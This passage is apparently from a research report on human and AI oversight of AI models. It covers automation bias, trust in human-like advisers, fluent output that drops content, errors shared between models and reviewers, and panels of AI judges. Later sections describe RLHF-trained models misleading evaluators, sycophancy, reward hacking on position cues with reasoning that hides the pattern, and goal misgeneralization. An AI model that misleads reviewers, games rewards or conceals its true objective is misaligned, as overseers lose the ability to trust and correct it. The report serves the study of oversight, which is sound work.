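Other aids have had mixed results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI's less certain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led people to miss more of the cases they were looking for. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect.

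Requests for approval could also be made easier to judge. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the request had shown the user a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. In the survey of developers, those who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and access to passwords. They may be more careful people, but such a list also gives a reviewer something specific to check.

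## Judging output that sounds human and competent

Reviewers usually form an impression of a piece of work from how it reads, before checking it. Language models nearly always make a good impression because they write fluently and politely whether or not they are right. A reviewer may miss a model's mistakes because the text lacks the clumsy wording that used to mark poor work, and if the model seems human, she may forgive the mistakes she does notice as she would a colleague's. Either could happen even if the model's errors are nothing like a person's.

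### Forgiving a human-like adviser

In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested whether people keep trusting an adviser longer when it seems human. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The difference was larger under greater uncertainty.

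Resilient trust can be useful when a good system makes one odd mistake. The parents who turned away from the chatbot Dewey could have benefited from more of it. But in these experiments the advice was getting worse, and someone who keeps trusting a failing adviser will probably follow more bad advice.

The differences between advisers largely disappeared once the researchers added human-like attempts to repair trust. An apology is one such attempt, and Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues found that an artificial agent rebuilt trust best when its apology both expressed feeling and gave information. A chatbot can produce such an apology immediately and still be just as likely to repeat the mistake.

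A replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), gave weaker results. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then with a recommendation from a human, robot, smart speaker or computer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust fell differently for different advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. With so few participants, they could have missed a small effect.

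People may also forgive a human more readily than an AI because they expected less of the human. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) gave people a partner who answered 12 problems correctly, then 12 wrongly, then 12 correctly. When the errors began, reported trust dropped more for a partner introduced as an AI than for one introduced as a human. But participants had trusted the AI more while its answers were correct, so their trust fell from a higher level. Trust in a social robot lay between the two.

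These experiments mostly concern trust, and an overseer can trust a model while still checking its work. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) also measured the physical reactions of 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a woman's voice and the name Iris. On a measure combining questionnaires with physical reactions, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, by about half a standard deviation. The difference came mainly from their heart rates and how startled they looked after a crash, as their answers about trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.14).

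People with Iris also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash. But the researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault, so the result doesn't show that people would blame a car less for its own errors if it had a name and a voice. The study's closest measure of scrutiny was how long people looked away from the simulator. Both self-driving groups looked away less than 3% of the time, which is too little to show whether Iris made anyone less watchful.

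### Why the evidence on human-like cues is mixed

Describing a product in human terms seems to have little effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two systems for legal recommendations. The description of one product in each pair, chosen at random, contained human-like language. Overall, people were no more likely to choose that product. In the first of two surveys, when the choice was about personal trust, people did pick products described as knowing or deciding things about 57% of the time, but the effect of such language depended on the product. Participants never used the products, and the language came from an advertisement rather than from the system itself. The study therefore measured stated preference and is weak evidence about people who read a model's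 output all day.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) came closer to that situation by having 1,256 people consult a chatbot about investing their savings. Its picture was a photograph of a man or an image of a computer, its name was "David" or a code, and its style was friendly or procedural. The friendly style made the chatbot seem more human, and the photograph had a smaller effect, but the name had none. None of these cues directly changed how much people trusted the chatbot.

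People who found the chatbot more human reported more trust in it, whichever version they saw. Seeming human may increase trust, or people who already trust a chatbot may be more likely to see it as human. The link was weaker among people who rated their own financial knowledge higher. Trained reviewers may therefore be less influenced by how human a model seems, although these participants judged their own expertise and received only one recommendation.

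Another experiment found large effects, perhaps because its participants could compare versions. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people each rated medical chatbots with several levels of human likeness, with and without empathic replies. Both a human-like appearance and empathy strongly raised reported trust. Comparison made a large difference in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023). Separate groups rated a humanoid robot's face and a camera lens as about equally human-like, but 17 people who saw both rated the face as much more human-like. An overseer usually works with one version of a model, so experiments that show each person a single version are a better guide to how she will react.

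Reported trust can also be a poor guide to whether people accept errors. The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* describes two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime, then read a witness statement containing false information, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how far the false information misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted it. This is evidence against the idea that a human appearance makes people more likely to accept errors, although the participants were witnesses relying on memory, not reviewers with a document to check.

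In the delegation experiment with "Morgan" and the "black box", the system's presentation affected how people used it, though not necessarily because of the name or logo. Overall, the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a friendly name or face will make trained reviewers careless.

### Fluent writing and missing content

Awkward sentences used to reveal the weaknesses of machine translation. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites Martindale and Carpuat's finding that users reacted strongly to clumsy translations but much less to fluent ones that failed to convey the full meaning. Language models have removed most of the clumsiness, so readers have to compare the translation with the source to find what is missing.

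Mao and colleagues tested how well 306 people judged output that sounds human and competent. The source texts were English, either simple stories or passages from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT-4 paraphrased them to make them easy to read, and a researcher then revised the paraphrases to restore lost content. Participants believed that a system called TransLingo had produced the versions by translating the texts into Chinese and back. Each participant saw either the paraphrases or the revised versions beside the originals and rated their quality from 1 to 7.

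To measure how much of the original each version kept, the researchers divided the number of content words that appeared in both texts by the number that appeared in either.

| | Shared content words | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stories, easier version | 38% | 5.27 |
| Simple stories, more faithful version | 71% | 5.85 |
| *Meditations*, easier version | 14% | 5.21 |
| *Meditations*, more faithful version | 45% | 5.23 |

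Readers preferred the more faithful version of the simple stories. But they rated a version of the *Meditations* that had lost far more of the original wording almost as highly as the more faithful one, even though the original was on the screen. Their reported trust in the system followed the same pattern. Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, where people can see the evidence but their judgement doesn't reflect it.

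Readers didn't rate the easier version significantly higher in either case. Some may also have noticed what the *Meditations* had lost and thought it an acceptable loss for clearer prose. The comparison is also limited because the researchers collected ratings of the two versions at different times and used only two texts of each kind. They measured opinions of quality and didn't ask anyone to find omissions. A trained reviewer with a checklist might have found many of them, but the result is a good reason not to treat her overall impression of a difficult document as a check of its accuracy. Mao and colleagues suggest testing interfaces that collect separate judgements of readability and faithfulness and flag possible omissions.

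People who have no original to compare with are in a weaker position. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied how the public judges medical answers. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors online and had an early language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 44% of the model's answers as low in accuracy.

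Three hundred people took part in the experiments. In one, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right only 50% to 53% of the time. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In another, participants who didn't know the source rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow the advice, some of which was potentially harmful.

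One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause was a collapsed lung, which needed a drainage tube. The model's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". This sounds careful, and a layperson could not easily tell that it didn't address the underlying problem.

Polished writing may not be the main reason people accepted poor answers. The AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' in length, emotional tone or a standard measure of reading ease, though participants found them slightly easier to understand (about 4.5 out of 5, against 4.3). Most participants probably lacked the knowledge to spot a medical error however it was worded. The study measured ratings and intentions, and its participants had little in common with trained reviewers. The four physicians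 identified inaccurate answers when asked specifically about accuracy.

Still, experts rated the AI's answers higher when they didn't know the source, so even experts don't judge by content alone. The trials with physicians described earlier did not vary how the advice was written. An assessor could test the effect of fluency by giving some reviewers a flawed answer in polished prose and others the same answer in clumsy prose, then comparing how many errors each group catches.

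### When a human manner carries information

People also signal uncertainty when they speak. A colleague who isn't sure of something may hesitate or let her voice rise at the end of a sentence, and listeners understand this without training. A model that did the same when its answers were less reliable could be easier to oversee than one that gave every answer in the same tone.

Carter and colleagues tested this with 98 students who identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. An automated adviser called SAM named each ship's type and heading, and was correct about half the time. SAM spoke to some students in a monotone and to others in a voice that rose and fell at random. For the rest, its voice rose only on the part of the advice that was wrong. Students could accept SAM's advice or enter their own answer.

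The researchers measured how well students told good advice from bad:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means a student accepted right and wrong advice equally often. The average d′ was 2.06 with the monotone, 2.16 with the random voice and 4.54 with the informative voice. A student equally prone to both kinds of mistake would accept 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice at a d′ of 2.06, and 99% and 1% at 4.54.

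Students found the random voice about as human-like as the informative one, so the benefit came from the information and not from sounding human. Whether SAM appeared as a robot's face or a camera lens made no difference to how well they used its advice. This study is the best evidence that a human manner can help people catch errors, because it measured which advice they accepted. But the students had practised recognizing SAM's tone, which was a perfect guide to its mistakes, and no language model detects its own mistakes that accurately.

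Language models can instead express uncertainty in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues showing that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's accuracy, trust and satisfaction. For this to work, a phrase has to indicate the same probability when a model uses it as when a person does. According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), language models differ from people in the probabilities they assign to such phrases. A reviewer who takes "very likely" in its ordinary sense could therefore skip an answer she should have checked.

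How a system displays uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words, on the relations an answer states, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have taken the marks as a sign that someone had already checked the answer, and so checked less themselves.

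An assessor can test whether a model's hedges predict errors by comparing the error rates of its hedged and unhedged answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, hedges on 100 of them, and gets 50 wrong. If 40 of the errors are in hedged answers, a hedged answer is wrong 40% of the time and a confident one about 1% of the time, so a reviewer should check the hedged answers first. If only 5 of the errors are in hedged answers, the error rate is 5% either way, and the hedges are as useless as SAM's random voice. Even in the better case, 10 errors remain among the 900 confident answers.

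## Finding the errors that model and reviewer share

A reviewer who is alert, unhurried and unmoved by good prose can still miss a mistake because she would have made it herself. A doctor who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together won't object when a model prescribes both. This problem with human-like errors is separate from misplaced trust and inattention.

### What an attentive reviewer can catch

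In the example that introduced kappa, a person and a model each got 100 of 1,000 items wrong. Suppose the person now reviews the model's answers by working out every item herself and comparing. She can catch 30 of the model's errors if she shares the other 70, and 90 if she shares only 10, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

These figures hold only if she and the model give the same wrong answer to every item they both fail. If their wrong answers differed, the mismatch would prompt a second look. An error also counts as caught here as soon as she disagrees with the model, but she will disagree on the items that only she got wrong, too. If she overruled the model every time, her own 100 errors would replace its 100, and the review would not reduce the number of errors. She needs a way to settle disagreements, such as looking up the answer. With 70 shared errors, she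 has 60 disagreements to settle and 70 errors remain, while with 10 shared errors, she has 180 to settle and 10 remain.

The calculation changes when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A programmer who would have forgotten about refunds herself can still discover, with a simple test, that a program ignores them. If c is the share of shared errors she recognizes on inspection, and d is the share of the other errors she catches, then:

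errors caught = d × unshared errors + c × shared errors

| | 70 errors shared | 10 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| She catches no shared errors (c = 0, d = 1) | 30 | 90 |
| She recognizes half of them (c = 0.5, d = 1) | 65 | 95 |
| She recognizes nine in ten (c = 0.9, d = 1) | 93 | 99 |
| She catches none, and gives up a third of her own right answers (c = 0, d = 0.67) | 20 | 60 |

The last row includes the model's influence on the reviewer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong. Shared errors therefore do the most harm in work such as reading scans or forecasting, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

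### What a person and a model gain from each other

Researchers call a person and an AI complementary when they do better together than either does alone. Beating the unaided person is a much lower standard. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that anyone can meet this lower standard by copying a more accurate AI.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) sets a different standard, requiring a person paired with a machine to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. The researchers had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence, and gave the same photographs to five image classifiers. A statistical model then combined each pair's judgements into one answer. It also estimated the correlation between the pair's underlying judgements, which was about 0.4 for a person and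 a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

For two equally able partners, their formula for the benefit of pairing reduces to:

strength of the pair = strength of one × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Strength here means how far the evidence for the right answer stands out from the noise, and ρ is the correlation. When ρ is 1, the second opinion adds nothing. If each partner is right 80% of the time in a choice between two options, the formula implies that together they would be right about 82% of the time when ρ is 0.7, 84% when it is 0.4 and 88% when it is 0.

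Steyvers and colleagues conclude that useful advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment", and they observe that this conflicts with the goal of building models that mimic human thinking. There is an exception when one partner is much stronger, because a higher correlation ρ lowers the pair's accuracy only if the ratio of the weaker partner's strength to the stronger's is greater than ρ. But such unequal pairs gain little from working together anyway. In the study's data, a person and a machine beat the other pairings only when the two were about equally accurate on their own.

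In that study, a formula combined the answers, but a reviewer has to weigh the model's answer against her own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse one error she can make, correlation neglect, which is treating the AI's advice as independent of what she already knows. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test raises that to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. An AI given only the same test result also estimates 75%. If she counts its agreement as a second test, she arrives at odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, although she has learned nothing new. In Amin and colleagues' theory, when the person's and the AI's information overlaps heavily, having the AI assist the person is never best, and one of them should decide alone. If doctors do count the same evidence twice, then when the AI shares their mistake,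 they will be more confident in it than if they had worked alone.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how different kinds of AI error affect the people using the AI. Volunteers on a citizen-science website watched clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or stalled, first alone and then with advice. The advice came from three simulated AI assistants that were equally accurate but made different errors. The volunteers were better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they worked well with an assistant that missed fewer stalls but raised more false alarms, which they could easily reject. Volunteers about as accurate as the AI varied most in whether its advice helped or hurt them. Inkpen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people and an AI tended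 to fail on the same cases, which limited how much people gained from seeing the AI's confidence.

### AI models as reviewers

Organizations increasingly use one model to check another, but the reviewer can share the errors of the model it checks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions without seeing the correct solutions. They measured the similarity of each pair with an extension of error consistency that also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours. Judges gave higher scores to models that made similar errors to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers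 adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it accepts wrong answers that it would have given. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This study and one by Goel and colleagues both found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The evidence in both studies came mainly from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues note that they showed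 a correlation but did not establish its cause.

Using several judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation of errors)

The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on the same kinds of question. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, which may favour people in this comparison.

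Newer models still share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, a given other judge is also wrong about six times in ten. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the majority vote of the three strongest judges was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel. Variety seems to help most where the best judges are weak. On a second set of responses, where those three were right only 71% of the time, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

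A majority vote can also reject the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that if every judge endorses the same error, the votes contain no sign of it.

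A human reviewer may therefore add more to a panel of models than another model would, because her errors are less like theirs. On the grid puzzles described earlier, models' failures were more like each other's than like people's. Training models to make human-like errors would reduce that advantage.

### How approval training can hide errors

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. An error lowers the rating only if the raters notice it.

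Suppose a model makes 50 errors of a kind that raters notice 90% of the time and 50 of a kind that they notice 20% of the time. If training removes every error a rater notices, 5 of the first kind and 40 of the second remain. The model now makes 45 errors instead of 100, but a reviewer who notices each kind as often as the raters do would catch only 28% of them, down from 55%. The training has still helped, because about 33 errors get past her instead of 45, but her catch rate from before the training would badly overstate the share she catches now.

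Training could also make wrong answers more persuasive, which would be worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of this in two small models. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

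| | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about texts, reward model trained on judgements of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about texts, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's faulty programs contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators usually looked for first. The programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

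A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), cast doubt on much of this evidence. It found that the training software had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the texts at all, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When the researchers repeated the training in one of the two text settings, with a newer model and the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher rewards no longer came with lower accuracy.

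Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. The software had also shortened about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that the reward model's limited information imitates that of real reviewers, who can't check long documents in the time they have.

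Both sides accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The corrected experiment suggests that a model can earn approval more easily by being right when the source of the reward has enough information to recognize a right answer. The danger is greatest in work that raters can't check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the danger could grow after release if developers count users' hasty approvals as successes and train the next model on them.

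Approval training can also create shared errors directly. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), people's preferences can make the reward favour agreement with the user, and the resulting model may reinforce a user's misconceptions. If a reviewer mentions a mistaken view while questioning such a model, it may adopt the mistake and appear to confirm it. She can avoid this by getting the model's answer before hinting at her own.

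### Known errors and existing safeguards

Defenders of human-like errors can reply that many existing safeguards against human mistakes don't depend on one reviewer's judgement. A sponge count can show that one is missing even when the surgeon and the nurse are both certain they removed them all.

Dung and Mai (2026) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* why the kind of safeguard matters. If ten safeguards each failed a tenth of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, the ten would be no better than one. In the example with 70 shared errors, a second reader who would make 50 of the same errors catches only the other 20. A laboratory test that misses a fifth of errors at random catches 56 and leaves 14, almost as few as the 10 that went uncaught when the reviewer and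 the model had little in common.

So the reply is strong where a count, a measurement or a test exists, and weaker where the only safeguard is another person with the same training. It also applies only to errors that people have discovered. No checklist catches a misconception that a whole profession shares, and approval training tends to leave in place the errors that raters miss.

When an overseer checks the items people find hard for human-like errors, she is checking the items she is most likely to get wrong herself. Looking at them longer may not help, so she would do better to send them to a specialist or have someone run a test.

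### Estimating the overlap

An assessor can measure the overlap in errors by having reviewers solve a sample of the model's real work without seeing its answers. The correct answers have to come from somewhere else, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or specialists with unlimited time. If people like the reviewers wrote the answer key, shared errors will count as correct and the overlap will look smaller than it is.

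The assessor then takes the items the model got wrong and counts those on which the reviewers gave the same wrong answer. The precision of the result depends more on the number of model errors in the sample than on the sample's total size. If reviewers share 70 of 100 errors, the 95% interval for the true proportion is about 60% to 78%. If they share 14 of 20, the interval is about twice as wide. An accurate model may make so few errors that the assessor has to collect them from past work. The collection must include errors that someone other than the reviewers found, because the errors the reviewers caught would not include the shared ones.

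Solving items unaided doesn't show what reviewers do when they see a finished answer, so the assessor also plants known errors of both kinds in their ordinary work. These should come from items the reviewers haven't already solved, with colleagues' unaided answers showing which errors count as shared. Suppose that 40% of the model's errors are shared, and that reviewers catch 25% of the planted shared errors and 80% of the others. Then:

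expected catch rate = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.58

Of every 100 errors the model makes, reviewers would miss 42, and 30 of those would be shared errors. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder would help them catch at most the other 12. To catch more of the 30, the organization would need a check that doesn't depend on what its reviewers believe.

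## Why tests of behaviour leave a model's objective open

An organization that caught every error a model made would still know only how the model had behaved in the work it checked. To predict what the model will do in new circumstances, the organization also has to know the model's objective. A good test record is weaker evidence about the objective than it looks, and human-like mistakes in the record don't strengthen that evidence.

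### Two objectives and a thousand tests

Suppose a company gives a coding model 1,000 tasks and uses automatic checks to decide whether each program is acceptable. The trainers wanted the model to write programs that meet the customer's needs, but its objective might instead be to write programs that pass the checks. As long as the checks are correct, the model would write the same program under either objective.

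Every result is then equally likely under either objective, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand results leave the odds unchanged. If the company began by thinking the intended objective nine times as likely as the other, it should still think so at the end. The model's mistakes don't help distinguish the objectives either. It may have failed 50 tasks by misreading a date or forgetting a special case, as a tired programmer might, but a model of the same ability that was only trying to pass the checks would have failed the same 50.

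Now suppose one more task has a faulty check that accepts only programs which ignore refunds. A model aiming to serve the customer might point out the fault 90% of the time, while a model aiming to pass the checks might do so only 5% of the time.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on the intended objective | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 tasks with correct checks | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
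| The model then points out the faulty check | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 | 162 to 1 | 99% |
| Or the model doesn't mention it | 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |

The 1,000 tests were still worth running because they measured ability and gave strong evidence against any objective that would have led to different behaviour even occasionally. An objective with a 1% chance of producing different behaviour on each task would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected in all of them. But the tests can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour on every task, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't help.

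### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes the best-known real example, an agent trained to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

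The reward was correct throughout training. Getting the coin and running to the right earned the same points, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Because a program generated the training levels, they were varied enough to teach the agent to handle obstacles it had never seen. But the coin's position relative to the end of the level never changed, so this variety did not separate the two objectives.

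The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins, so someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the standard agent was trying to get coins and wasn't very good at it.

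The agent could have learned to run right or to head for the wall, since both unintended objectives fitted the training. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

It is hard to know in advance how much variation an agent needs in training. In a maze game, researchers always put the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within an area around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large. Another agent learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so an observer who thought it was looking for lines would have had no warning.

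*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a way to find useful variation automatically, by favouring training levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent with the wrong objective tends to do badly on levels where that objective conflicts with the intended one, so the method trains it more on those levels. This reduced goal misgeneralization, but the method can only use conflicts that the level generator can produce.

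Language models can pick up an unintended objective from a handful of examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer works out expressions such as x + y − 3. Every sample had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer, although its instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values. It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first, as the computer had done in all ten samples. Shah and colleagues call asking that question a goal because this describes the behaviour well, and their definition doesn't require the model to have an inner desire.

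### Later evidence from language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment similar to CoinRun that trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The models learned to pursue the answer's position, and their behaviour also changed on questions unlike those in training.

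The same paper cites earlier work in which researchers rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. The models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Such reasoning would look to a reviewer like an honest mistake. The paper also cites a study by Young in which models followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of those cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its working but not in its answer.

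*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on something narrow, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave across many subjects. A model trained on harmful advice has learned from bad examples, unlike the CoinRun agent, but in both cases tests that resembled the training would miss most of what had changed.

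Researchers set up these conditions deliberately. The experiments show that language models can learn unintended objectives, but not how often ordinary training leads to them.

### Separating aims from mistakes

Moving the coin was informative because the researchers could assume that the agent was good at pursuing its objective, whatever that was. Without that assumption, even unlimited observation is not enough to identify an agent's objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this for an observer trying to work out what a person wants, and the argument applies to a model too.

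They imagine that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour, π, into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases and lapses. A split fits the behaviour if:

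p(R) = π

Every reward function fits with some planner. The observer can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The CoinRun agent's behaviour, for instance, fits all of these descriptions:

| What the agent is after | How it pursues that |
|---|---|
| The coin | Badly, because it looks in the wrong place |
| The right-hand end of the level | Well |
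| Nothing | It runs right regardless |
| Staying away from the right-hand end | It always picks the worst action for its purpose |

When explanations fit equally well, people usually choose between them by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd splits are close to the simplest possible, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. In one, the person values nothing and simply acts this way. In another, she values doing exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.

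Every sensible split of behaviour into a reward and a planner also has an opposite that is about as simple. If the observer reverses the reward and makes the planner seek low values instead of high ones, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. An observer who prefers simpler explanations therefore can't tell someone who wants a thing from someone who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wishes.

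The theorem depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true split can be written very briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but no one has settled what that means. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible split is more complex than the absurd ones because human biases take so much detail to describe. In one experiment, an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of the planner would have to include that difference. Even if Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about the sensible split being more complex, the mirror-image problem remains.

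### What an error can hide

Calling an action a mistake assumes an objective that it failed to serve. The CoinRun agent made a mistake if its objective was to get the coin, but not if it was to reach the end of the level. An overseer who calls an error human-like has usually also assumed that the model has a human objective.

We can sometimes test that assumption by looking at the pattern of a model's errors. Suppose a model prepares sales reports for a manager and gets 20 figures wrong, 16 of them in a direction that will please him. The table gives the probability of exactly 16 such errors out of 20 under three explanations.

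| Explanation | Chance that each error pleases the manager | Chance of 16 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at accuracy and makes random slips | 50% | 0.5% |
| Aims to please the manager | 80% | 22% |
| Aims at accuracy but has a human bias towards good news | 80% | 22% |

The result is about 47 times more likely if the model aims to please than if it makes random slips. But people who are trying to be accurate also lean towards good news. If the model has learned that bias, we can't tell from its errors whether it is trying to please or trying to be accurate. Human-like errors can therefore hide an unintended objective when human bias would lead to similar errors.

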